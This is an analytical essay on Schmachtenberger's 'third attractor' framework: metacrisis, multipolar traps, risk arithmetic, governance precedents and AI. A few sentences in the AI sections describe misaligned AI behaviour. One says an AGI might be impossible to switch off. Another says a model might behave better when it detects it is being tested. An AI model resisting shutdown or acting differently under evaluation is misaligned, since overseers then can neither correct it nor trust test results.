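# Schmachtenberger's "third attractor": a civilization between catastrophe and dystopia

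## What the third attractor is and where the idea came from

The third attractor is a proposed future in which a stable social order prevents global catastrophes without giving anyone unchecked central power. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who popularized the term, argues that increasingly powerful technology is pulling societies toward one of two bad outcomes. One is catastrophe, a breakdown that occurs when dangerous power spreads widely and nobody restrains it. The other is dystopia, oppressive central control without effective checks.

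Schmachtenberger works mainly through long recorded conversations. He co-founded the company Neurohacker Collective and directed its research and development. Helena's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* lists his interests as catastrophic risk, the decay of civilizations and collective intelligence, meaning how well a group, market or government can perceive, decide and act as a whole. He is also a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on how societies work out what is true and how they might handle large risks. According to The Consilience Project's *About the Project*, the project belongs to the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and no longer releases articles on a regular schedule. Its articles carry no individual bylines and the institute takes responsibility for their content, so they are weak evidence of what Schmachtenberger thinks, although he is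 listed first on the team, as its strategist.

### Valleys and ridges

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A ball on hilly ground covered in thick syrup creeps downhill and stops at the bottom of a valley. The valley bottom is an attractor, a state that a system moves toward by itself from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The slopes leading down to it make up its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ball ends up there. Ridges separate the basins. A ball can balance on a ridge, but the slightest push sends it down one side or the other.

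Let x stand for the condition of a society, with scattered, unrestrained power toward the negative end and total central control toward the positive end. Let dx/dt be the speed at which x changes. A simple equation with two valleys is

dx/dt = x − x³

The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a society exactly at one of those points stays there. Between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is positive and x rises toward 1. Above 1 it is negative and x falls back toward 1. Negative values move toward −1 in the same way. The attractors are therefore −1, whose basin is all the negative numbers, and 1, whose basin is all the positive numbers. The middle point, 0, is unstable. A society that starts almost balanced, at 0.01, reaches 0.5 after about four units of time and keeps moving toward 1, so its members could hold the middle only by steering constantly.

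Now take

dx/dt = −x(x² − 1)(x² − 4)

Here the middle is stable. A displacement of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0002 within one unit of time, and a society anywhere between −1 and 1 drifts back to 0 without help. The ridges have moved out to −1 and 1, and two more stable states lie beyond them, at −2 and 2. A large enough shock can still carry the society over a ridge into one of the outer valleys.

Both equations are illustrations, and neither is Schmachtenberger's. He uses the vocabulary loosely. In an early interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he applied the term "strange attractor" to competitors who all end up breaking an agreement, and also to governments and corporations that draw in people who want power. In mathematics, the term refers to the intricate long-run pattern of a chaotic system. But calling the good alternative a third attractor implies that the second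 equation is the better likeness, and that a decent order, once established, would recover from moderate shocks by itself. Someone can agree that catastrophe and dystopia are both likely and terrible, and still think that the first equation is the better likeness and that keeping society in the middle will always take effort. There may also be no middle valley today, in which case new institutions would have to create one.

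### The metacrisis and its generator functions

Schmachtenberger thinks present institutions cannot avoid both catastrophe and dystopia because of what he calls the metacrisis. Many global risks, he argues, share underlying causes and cannot be solved one at a time. He explained the word in *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis* (2023), a conversation with Iain McGilchrist and John Vervaeke at Merton College, Oxford. He began with a more familiar term, "polycrisis", which describes how crises interact. One can set off another, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, he said, nuclear deterrence and the Bretton Woods financial system kept the superpowers from nuclear war after the Second World War, but they also helped to bring about the worldwide supply chains and economic growth that now strain the planet's ecological limits. "Metacrisis" refers to the underlying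 dynamics that give rise to such crises.

The Consilience Project suggests that the concept may serve as "a unified theory for making sense of the world". That is an ambitious role, and how much the concept explains depends on which underlying causes one includes.

Schmachtenberger's term for such a cause is a generator function: something that keeps producing new catastrophic risks, so that averting any single one only buys time until the next. He named three in 2021, according to the summary of a podcast in Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021):

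- rivalrous dynamics, or competition at the expense of others or of a shared resource, as in arms races and the tragedy of the commons;
- the consumption of the natural and social base on which society depends, with examples that run from the biosphere to human attention;
- exponential technology, his term for technology that helps to make better versions of itself, so that its power compounds.

Any civilization that fails to address all three will, in the hosts' paraphrase, "inexorably self-terminate".

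Schmachtenberger's list was different in the interview on The Jim Rutt Show about two years earlier. Rivalry came first there too, but exponential technology was the multiplier that made rivalry fatal, not a separate item. The second item, close to its later version, was that people replace living systems that repair themselves, such as forests, with manufactured things that don't, such as houses. The third was that breaking things is easier than building them, which he connected with a habit of solving narrowly defined problems in ways that create bigger ones. He said one could prove that every catastrophic risk comes from these three sources, though the proof would take more time than the interview allowed.

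 Revising such a list is normal in a young theory, but it sits badly with the claim that the original three were provably complete.

### How the wording developed

That earlier interview included most of the argument, but not yet the two attractors. Schmachtenberger said that civilization would either destroy itself or adopt a radically different model. The interview also included a discussion of Chinese-style state surveillance as one way to stop small groups from using devastating weapons. He predicted that this would collapse too, because a state that controls its people so tightly cannot innovate fast enough to keep up with a changing world. If he is right, dystopia is not strictly an attractor, since a society would pass through it on the way to collapse.

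People around Schmachtenberger were also searching for a stable alternative. The Portal Wiki's *On Avoiding Apocalypses* (2020) introduces him as someone others see as a leader of "Game B", a subculture that hopes to replace the competitive logic of present societies.

The three-attractor scheme appears in a June 2021 episode of *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the nonprofit that former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris co-founded. According to the hosts' summary, a society could collapse before the Second World War without bringing down the others. The atomic bomb changed that, and the superpowers managed the new danger through the Bretton Woods agreements, the United Nations and mutually assured destruction. Since then, several more countries have acquired nuclear weapons, non-state groups have gained access to other means of catastrophe,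 and humanity has begun to run into planetary limits. In the hosts' account, the old arrangement is no longer adequate, so the world is drifting toward one of two states, which they called oppression and chaos.

China's digital authoritarianism was the example of oppression. The example of chaos was regulatory failure in the West, where the state often fails to keep the market in check, though this is milder than the word "chaos" suggests. The third attractor was to be the people, "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology", and Schmachtenberger called for a new cultural enlightenment to get there. These categories are not quite parallel, because oppression and chaos are conditions of a society, whereas the Center for Humane Technology defined the third attractor as a "force" that manages risk. An educated public might well sustain a good social order, but it would have to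 act through institutions, and the hosts named none.

The phrase became a title in August 2022, when the interview channel Rebel Wisdom released a two-part conversation lasting four and a half hours. The Consilience Project's announcement, *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), states that exponential technology increases both destructive and creative capacities. It now describes chaos as "some kind of chaotic breakdown" and adds a cause for authoritarian control, which develops "in response". It ends by asking what a third option would look like. Civilization Emerging's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, on Schmachtenberger's own site, lists the conversation's chapters. None is named after the third attractor, which suggests that "search" was the right word. A chapter on the two attractors takes about three minutes. Much of the first part covers particular risks, incentives and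 multipolar traps, in which each competitor must do something harmful because those who abstain lose. One chapter title rejects benevolent dictatorship as a way out, and education, the heart of the 2021 answer, gets about eleven minutes near the end.

In 2023 Schmachtenberger turned to AI, talking with Liv Boeree in March for the first episode of her show, Win-Win Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), and with Nate Hagens in May, in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023). The names of the two bad outcomes were also changing. Manifest Nirvana's *Resources* includes a Wikiversity page from June 2023 that sketches a research agenda for a future of neither catastrophe nor dystopia. By January 2025 Schmachtenberger's institute had published a similar pair of terms. Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025)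 warns of "catastrophic risks and control dystopias" and argues that there is no historical precedent for a strategy that could prevent them.

### Harris's narrow path and the spiritual reading

The best-known similar idea is probably Tristan Harris's "narrow path" for AI. In a TED talk on 9 April 2025, Harris described two directions society could take. It can "let it rip" and spread AI's power to every business, laboratory and teenager, or it can "lock it down" and leave that power with a few companies or states. In the transcript, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025), he says of the first direction, "we call this endgame attractor chaos", and names dystopia as an endgame of the second. He wanted "a narrow path where power is matched with responsibility" between the two. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), his edited text, omits the word "attractor" and calls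 chaos and dystopia "probable outcomes".

Harris does not mention Schmachtenberger in either version, but his debt to him is clear. The Center's 2021 podcast page describes Schmachtenberger as Harris's friend and mentor, and Civilization Emerging's *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger* records that the two were guests together on Joe Rogan's show. The edited talk also includes thanks to Boeree, and to a Chris Eddy and an Alex Randall, whose names match those of two people on the Consilience Project's team.

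Harris makes a weaker claim with his metaphor, however, because he does not suggest that a society knocked off the path would return to it on its own. His narrow path with a drop on each side corresponds to the ridge in the first equation, and he proposes measures to steer society along it, such as product liability to guard against chaos and whistleblower protection to guard against dystopia.

Harris's later usage is looser. Talking to Hagens in March 2026, he listed misuse and loss of control alongside concentrated power and ubiquitous surveillance, without sorting them into two outcomes (transcript, The Great Simplification, 2026). The following month he told the podcaster Sam Harris that the AI arms race was "kind of an attractor" (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). He was using the word for something that drives events, whereas in Schmachtenberger's scheme an attractor is the state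 in which events settle.

Followers have also tightened the argument. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* says that the obvious cure for each failure pushes society toward the other. The 2022 announcement contains only half of that, control as a response to breakdown, and the symmetrical wording is the follower's. *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asks why that community was barely engaging with this work despite its strong interest in catastrophic risk. One reply encouraged a proper review and admitted to a skeptical "uninformed prior".

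The term departs furthest from its original meaning in a podcast by Daniela Bomatter, a former head of the Swiss government's energy program who now runs an ashram in Tiruvannamalai, India. In *Co-Creating the Third Attractor*, Bomatter credits Schmachtenberger with popularizing the phrase and keeps his two dangers, collapse and control. Her third attractor is "a conscious, regenerative, life-affirming future", which she groups with Game B, the Noosphere and the Second Renaissance. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) announced a week-long "Third Attractor Laboratory" at the ashram for January 2026, on the "inner and outer dynamics" of planetary change. Her reading has some basis in Schmachtenberger, who also thinks that people must become wiser to handle the power they are acquiring. But it puts more emphasis on the awakening of those who hold power than on institutions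 that can restrain it, and a society where most people had awakened could still lack a reliable way to stop the few who hadn't.

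## Why civilization might drift toward catastrophe or dystopia

Schmachtenberger makes his case for the two bad outcomes piecemeal, over many interviews. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Technology raises destructive power and spreads it to more actors.
2. Multipolar traps stop competitors from holding back.
3. Without restraint, catastrophe therefore becomes very likely in time.
4. Restraint strong enough to prevent every catastrophe requires centralized power.
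5. Such power escapes its checks, and someone captures or corrupts it.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to catastrophe, and premises 4 and 5 lead from there to dystopia. Schmachtenberger must mean that premises 4 and 5 hold only for the kinds of institutions that exist today, because if they always held, there would be no third attractor.

### Premise 1: destructive power grows and spreads

On the DarkHorse Podcast, Schmachtenberger told the host, the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein, that the atomic bomb is no longer the only weapon that can cause a catastrophe. He said that gene-editing tools such as CRISPR have made biological weapons cheap, and that there are now "dozens of catastrophe weapons held by many dozens of actors", some of whom are outside any government.

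The growth in power is hard to dispute, but its spread is less certain. He named none of these actors, and no non-state group has shown that it has a weapon capable of causing a global catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with ample money and trained scientists, tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s but killed nobody with either. It then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Making such weapons takes practical skill that written instructions rarely convey, and a small group has to learn it in secret.

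That barrier may be falling. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for roughly $100,000. AI could also supply some of the missing skill. In The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), Nate Hagens summarizes an essay in which an AI developer reports that the company's tests suggest AI may already double or triple a would-be weapon maker's chance of success. How alarming that is depends on the starting chance and on how many people try.

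### Premise 2: competitors cannot afford to hold back

On The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger described to Hagens a simple multipolar trap involving two tribes and a forest. If one tribe spares the trees, the other cuts them anyway and uses the wealth in the next war, so both cut faster than they need to.

His plow example adds a new technology. In the 2023 conversation on organism.earth, he called it a thought experiment that "didn't happen exactly this way anywhere". An animist people hunts buffalo, protects the calves and believes in the animal's spirit. To use a plow, it would have to castrate a bull and whip the ox along the furrow, which it finds repugnant. A neighboring people accepts the plow, harvests a large surplus, grows in number and survives the bad years. When the two peoples clash, the one without plows loses. He calls the plow "obligate" because anyone who wants to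 survive must now adopt it or something comparable.

He told a bolder version of the story in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, saying that animism disappeared wherever the plow spread and that digging sticks could not produce enough grain to matter. Both claims go too far. Indian farmers plowed with oxen for thousands of years in a culture that held cattle sacred, and the Aztecs fed large cities on maize without plows. He conceded that his account was "reductionist". The trap requires only a technology that gives its users an advantage over those who refuse it.

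The payoff table below illustrates this with two neighboring societies, A and B, that can each adopt the plow or abstain. The scores are invented and represent how well each society does by its own values, counting both its way of life and its safety. A's score is listed first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. Adopting is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both adopt and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

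An authority can change the result by fining adopters. With a fine above 2, a society does better to abstain whatever its neighbor does. A fine of 1.5 leaves two stable outcomes, one where both abstain and one where both adopt. If both are abstaining, a society that adopts gets 2.5 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to adopt. But if B has adopted, A does better to adopt too, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

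If the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, they can sustain restraint without the fine. Say both abstain until one defects, and then both adopt forever. The defector gains 1 point once and loses 1 in every later round, so abstaining is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above 50%. This fails if the defector can conquer its neighbor before the neighbor responds, or can hide what it is doing.

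People do escape such traps. Weinstein cited the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves. In a later conversation on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger described the Sabbath as a law against a trap in which everyone must work every day because some people do. He also said that peoples of the Pacific Northwest had rules requiring that better hooks and lines be used to shorten the working day rather than to catch more fish. The potlatch, a ceremony of giving wealth away, was in his account a way to dispose of surpluses that might have tempted neighbors to attack.

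But in those cases, people could see what others were doing and punish them for it. Schmachtenberger's counterexample on the DarkHorse Podcast was a ban on autonomous drone weapons. He thinks every general knows that such weapons put everyone in more danger, but each state would suspect the others of running secret programs, and so would either refuse to sign or sign and cheat. He told Hagens that AI developers cut corners on safety because they fear a less ethical rival will win. The premise is strongest for technologies that are easy to hide and can quickly give one side a decisive advantage, and much weaker for missile silos, which satellites can count.

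### Premise 3: unrestrained risk adds up

On the Future Thinkers podcast, Schmachtenberger argued that rivalry always does harm, that technology multiplies the harm, and that exponential growth in harm "eventually taps out" when the world can no longer absorb it.

The following calculation is not his, but it shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose that each of N independent actors has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

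1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(N × T)

Over 50 years, that comes to about 5% for 10 actors, 39% for 100 and over 99% for 1,000, even though no single actor has become more dangerous.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that in any given year either all 1,000 actors caused a catastrophe or none did, the 50-year figure would be only 0.5%. Real cases lie somewhere between. The calculation also holds each actor's risk constant, and here the claim that such a civilization must end has a gap. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the total risk in each successive year. The chance of surviving forever is

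(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If every yearly risk is below 100%, this product is greater than zero whenever the yearly risks add up to a finite number. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up without limit, leaving a 37% chance of surviving a century and no chance of surviving forever. But if the risk starts at 1% and better defenses cut it by a twentieth each year, the yearly risks add up to 20% and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%.

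A proof that catastrophe must come eventually could be less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. These yearly risks add up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain eventually, yet the chance of getting through the first million years is about 87%.

The outcome therefore depends on whether defenses can keep up. Schmachtenberger accepts that technology increases both creative and destructive capacities, but he thinks protection usually comes too late. His example on The Great Simplification (2024) was leaded gasoline, which the law restricted only after it had done enormous damage to children's brains. Americans began buying it in the 1920s, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. He wants developers of technologies that could do irreversible harm to prove them safe first. Commercial pressure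 works against this, since a company that examines its risks thoroughly can lose the market to one that doesn't. He told Weinstein that organizations had hired him to analyze risks and then balked when he began to show them the serious ones.

Lead is a fair example of how slowly institutions can react, but they sometimes act before any harm occurs. In 1974, before any known accident, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules. They were a small profession with little money at stake, which is seldom true of technologies that companies and armies depend on.

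### Premise 4: preventing every catastrophe requires central power

Schmachtenberger told Hagens that within a country, the state can break a multipolar trap by force. For example, it can create a national park and jail anyone who logs there. No such authority exists above states, and punishing a nuclear power or an indispensable trading partner can do more damage than the harm it is meant to stop. A power able to stop everyone everywhere would need enormous reach, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies could call for worldwide preventive policing.

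Hagens objected that states often fail to restrain themselves even at home. Germany was burning more coal to replace Russian gas, and Brazil was clearing rainforest for soybeans. Schmachtenberger answered that competition between countries forces them to keep growing. He said that a monopoly of force makes it possible to break a trap, but not necessarily politically feasible. History suggests that some traps can also be broken without central power.

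The best evidence is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement by two dozen countries to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 over most of the world. Members limited trade with outsiders and paid poorer countries to switch, which changed the payoffs much as a fine would. When scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

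Schmachtenberger regards this success as "different in kind" from the problems ahead. Governments had to change only one industry, but every industry and every army needs energy. That is a good reason to expect less from climate treaties. This reasoning barely applies to biological weapons, because hardly any industry depends on them.

Smallpox was an easier case because no country gained from having the disease at home, so there was no trap to break. It was still infecting more than 10 million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped, even during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But the Soviet Union also worked in secret to turn the virus into a weapon, although it had joined a treaty that banned such work.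 Schmachtenberger expects this kind of cheating.

Nuclear arms control has a mixed record. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and there are nine nuclear powers today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, which could still devastate much of the world. Under a 1987 treaty, Washington and Moscow destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But the United States left that treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, ended in February 2026.

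Schmachtenberger sees the postwar order as a settlement designed for a world with few nuclear powers. He told Weinstein that economic growth let countries gain without fighting, and that mutually assured destruction worked for "one catastrophe weapon and two superpowers". Deterrence becomes harder as the number of armed parties rises, because each pair needs its own balance of threats. Two parties make one pair, nine make 36, and 50 make 1,225. Deterrence also requires that the defender can identify the attacker and that the attacker has something to lose.

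The two-superpower picture is a simplification, since Britain, France and China all had the bomb by 1964. Luck also helped keep the peace. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Still, Schmachtenberger has good reason to treat the period as an exception to a history in which people always used the weapons they developed, because no state has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war.

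None of the three arrangements involved a world government, and none prevented every violation. Whether imperfect compliance is good enough depends on the number of actors. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 actors would each have to become 100 times less dangerous to bring the 50-year risk down to 5%. Treaties have helped to contain nine nuclear powers, but nobody has yet shown that similar agreements could contain a thousand laboratories.

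Schmachtenberger himself allows for this possibility. He told Hagens that the world needs effective global governance, but that it "does not have to be a government" and could be a decentralized process. An agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring the rest of the world along. Premise 4 is therefore best read as a warning about what frightened governments will resort to.

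### Premise 5: central power escapes its checks

He supports the last premise mostly by asking how anything so powerful could stay honest and who would check it. He doesn't think human nature settles the matter. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared the desire for power to the taste for sugar and fat, which does not make everyone obese, and said that Buddhist societies had handled it differently. That claim is hard to reconcile with Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country that has spent most of its time since independence under military rule.

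A better argument is that a permanent world authority would have many leaders, and a single bad one could make it a lasting dictatorship even if most were decent. If each new leader had a 5% chance of seizing power permanently (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 20 would do so is 64%. This argument has the same gap as premise 3, because the risk could shrink as institutions mature. Several democracies with nuclear arsenals still change governments peacefully after elections. But their citizens can emigrate, read foreign newspapers and ask other countries for help, while people under a world authority would have no country outside its control to turn to.

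The resulting dystopia might not last. Schmachtenberger told Fridman that oppression works for a while and then fails, through revolt or because it "can't innovate enough", and that until then it is "miserable for most people in it". He also described societies as "toggling" between chaos and oppression. This is a problem for his scheme, which treats catastrophe and dystopia as two attractors, because a system that keeps moving between two conditions does not settle in either. If the pattern repeats regularly, mathematicians call it a limit cycle, which is a single attractor.

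But his reasons for expecting dystopia to fail are open to doubt. In the same conversation, he praised China for building high-speed rail and lifting 300 million people out of poverty, and said that authoritarian states were in some ways coordinating better than the United States. Falling behind is most dangerous for a state with rivals, and a world government would have none. Automated surveillance could also make revolt much harder to organize. A global dystopia might therefore last far longer than the Soviet Union's 69 years.

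### Whether the two outcomes exclude each other

Central control doesn't guarantee safety either. A society can suffer dystopia and catastrophe together, and one can cause the other. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported inflated harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961. Critics who might have corrected the error had good reason to keep quiet. Schmachtenberger observed that Stalin could not have ruled so large a territory without trains and modern communications, and Fridman connected the train with the starvation of millions.

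In the forum thread *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Robert Bunge, a college teacher, argues that the authoritarian outcome grows out of the uncoordinated one, because competition between countries drives each one to centralize power at home. Bunge also doubts that "civilization" is a single system with clear boundaries. If it isn't, one region could end up under tight control, another in disorder and a third under tolerable government.

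The two outcomes also don't cover all the possibilities. The world could stagnate, go through a series of disasters and recover from each, or improve its defenses by trial and error without ever reaching a stable order. A defender of Schmachtenberger can reply that he never claimed to list every future. In 2022, the Consilience Project described chaos and authoritarian control as two of the most likely outcomes, which allows for others. This reply answers the charge of a false dichotomy, but it weakens the case for the third attractor, because a society might avoid both dangers for centuries by dealing with problems as they arise, without a new stable order.

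## What a third attractor would have to do, and what it means for AI

Schmachtenberger set two requirements for the third attractor in his May 2023 conversation with Nate Hagens on organism.earth. It must provide enough global coordination to prevent catastrophic failures and have checks and balances that keep anyone from capturing or corrupting the coordinating power.

Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. A world of small independent communities would have no central power to capture, but also no way to stop one community from building a terrible weapon. A world police force with unlimited powers could prevent that, but nobody would be able to restrain it.

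### Why he rejects a wise ruler and a central AI

Schmachtenberger (2022), in *In Search of the Third Attractor (part 2)*, rejects benevolent dictatorship. His objection to a central AI, which he explained to Hagens, applies to human rulers too. He argued that if several groups used AI to run the economy and account for pollution and other hidden costs that markets ignore, they would still compete and fall into multipolar traps. If only one group had such a system, it would be "a central point of failure, capture, and corruption".

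Even an incorruptible ruler would have to decide what to aim for. Schmachtenberger argued that any list of measurable goals omits something that matters. GDP, for example, can rise because of war and addiction. Adding measures of inequality and carbon emissions helps, but a powerful optimizer would still sacrifice whatever the list left out.

Suppose a planner divides 10 units of effort between output, which it measures, and soil, which it doesn't, and that welfare is the product of the two amounts. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. A weak planner that shifts only one unit toward output gets 6 × 4 = 24, which is only slightly worse. A strong planner that puts everything into output gets 10 × 0 = 0. The example is invented, and welfare falls to zero only because the formula treats soil as irreplaceable. But it shows why a flawed goal that does little harm in a weak system can be disastrous in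 a strong one.

When Schmachtenberger and Hagens returned to the subject in July 2024, Schmachtenberger said that AI is the first technology that could replace finance, because software can store value, keep accounts and mediate exchange. In his view, the case against central planning predates AI, and sensors could now track every good and resource. This underrates that case. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners lack knowledge because it is scattered among millions of people, who reveal much of it only when they choose what to buy and sell. Sensors don't record, for example, what someone would give up for a shorter commute. Schmachtenberger's own point about unmeasured values supports Hayek, and it is a reason to distrust a central AI, even one that nobody captures.

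### Better collective intelligence

He instead wants a system "wiser than democracy or capitalism" that would use computation as democracy used the printing press. He regards markets and democracies as forms of collective intelligence, since both combine the judgments of many people. He told Hagens that nobody founding a democracy today would build it as the Americans did in 1776. Today's founders would consider voting from home, digital identity, cryptographic records of where information came from and AI that combines people's views, and they might not even rely on voting. He also thinks that people act more wisely in small groups, where they know one another, and he hopes that computation can help much larger groups do the same while people still make the decisions.

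The comparison with printing is less encouraging than it sounds, because printing made large democracies practical but was equally useful to their enemies. Gutenberg was printing with movable type in the 1450s, more than three centuries before the US Constitution. In the meantime, kings printed their decrees and pamphleteers inflamed Europe's religious wars.

Jonah Wilberg writes in *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* that Schmachtenberger points to a more recent example, Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. In 2015, Taiwanese citizens used a program called Polis to discuss how the state should regulate Uber. They could post short statements and vote on other people's but not reply, which made it hard to quarrel. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that had support in every group. The government drew on those statements when it wrote its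 rules.

This does improve how a public can form a view, and it gives nobody new power over others. But it meets only the requirement for checks. Taiwan's government could already enforce the rules on Uber, and it was free to ignore the consultation. No such authority exists over rival states developing weapons, and finding statements they all agree with would not stop any of them from cheating.

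Education has the same limitation. Schmachtenberger described a loop in which wiser people create better institutions, which raise wiser people. His example of a culture that brought up children this way was Buddhist Tibet before Mao. (Old Tibet was not a good example of checks on power, since monasteries and nobles held many peasants in hereditary service.) But in the same conversation, he used China's takeover of Tibet to show that a society can lose to a stronger one without being worse. He accepts this limitation, and says that people who get things right only for themselves still fail.

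### AI in the service of markets

Schmachtenberger defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, he told Hagens, the world's corporations and states already form a "general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on human minds. Its market incentives reward some people for finding new ways to turn the world into money and others for exploiting what they find. An unsigned summary of his March 2023 conversation with Liv Boeree, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, attributes a similar idea to it, that capitalism acts as a misaligned superintelligence, with goals that conflict with human welfare. Near the end of his talk with Hagens, however, he said that they had not finished answering whether the market is a superintelligence.

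The analogy is useful for thinking about externalities, the costs that buyers and sellers impose on everyone else. But a market has no single plan, and governments can change what it rewards. Schmachtenberger doubts governments can change those rewards enough, because he thinks the market as we know it would collapse if companies had to pay the full cost of what they do. In 2024 he gave the example of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. By his figures, the PFAS industry is worth $30 billion to $40 billion a year, while cleaning up each year's new pollution would cost $16 trillion, at least 400 times as much.

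Those figures are a strong argument for making less PFAS, but they don't show that including the cost of pollution in prices would destroy the market, since preventing pollution is often far cheaper than removing it. In 1995 the United States began to cap sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and let their owners trade permits. The electricity market has survived, and the plants now emit over 90% less sulfur dioxide than in 1990, partly because natural gas has displaced coal.

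Schmachtenberger fears that AI will make markets better at what they already do. Going by its chapter list, *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, his discussion with Boeree, spends about eight minutes on how AI accelerates existing problems and four on cooperation. He told Hagens that AI has a wider range of uses than other dangerous technologies. A nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone design a virus, whereas AI can help with viruses, drones, propaganda and the chips for better AI. It therefore makes almost everyone, including people its developers never meant to help, better at pursuing almost any goal. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tested this by making a drug-discovery program seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have to make the poison, but the program had done much of the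 design work.

He also considers AI a risk in itself. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could set its own goals and pursue them across many fields, and people might be unable to switch it off. Even if people prevented this, companies and armies would still use weaker systems to do harm faster.

An accelerant can speed up remedies too, and Schmachtenberger names several, from cancer treatments to better batteries. He expects the harm to outweigh the benefits for an economic reason. Hagens cited figures showing that energy efficiency has improved by 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen by 63%. Both men see this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes an activity so much cheaper that people end up using more of the resource. But the figures alone don't prove this. If efficiency means output per unit of energy, output grew to 1.36 × 1.63, or about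 2.2 times its 1990 level. With 1990 technology, the same output would have required about 120% more energy instead of 63% more. The paradox holds only if the efficiency gains themselves caused most of that growth in output, and population growth and industrialization in Asia also contributed heavily. Schmachtenberger is still right to conclude that efficiency does not reduce total use unless something else limits it. He suggests closing a megawatt of fossil-fuel capacity for every megawatt of renewable power that opens.

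AI also threatens the checks on power. Hagens asked whether 95% of humanity could be swatted away like gnats if they objected to what AI's owners were doing. "Not yet," Schmachtenberger answered, "but very soon." Tyrants used to need informers to watch people and soldiers to shoot them, but AI can read everyone's messages, and autonomous weapons may make it possible to kill without a soldier's consent. This makes his two requirements harder to meet the longer the world waits.

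### The burden of proof

His most concrete demand is that developers prove dangerous technologies safe first. Without this rule, he told Hagens in 2024, "I don't think we make it."

The drug industry already works this way. Since 1938, US law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress acted only after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, so the law also illustrates Schmachtenberger's complaint that regulation comes after the harm.

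It is less clear what would count as proof for AI. Schmachtenberger concedes that nobody can foresee every effect of a technology, although he thinks companies use this as an excuse for not trying. Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A popular model could pass that many uses within minutes of its release. A model may also behave better during a test if it can detect that it is being tested. The rule would therefore need a standard short of certainty, and someone with the authority to set it. Delay can also do harm, as Schmachtenberger acknowledges when he says that a parent whose daughter is dying of cancer won't want to hear about slowing down.

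### A current case: pacing the frontier

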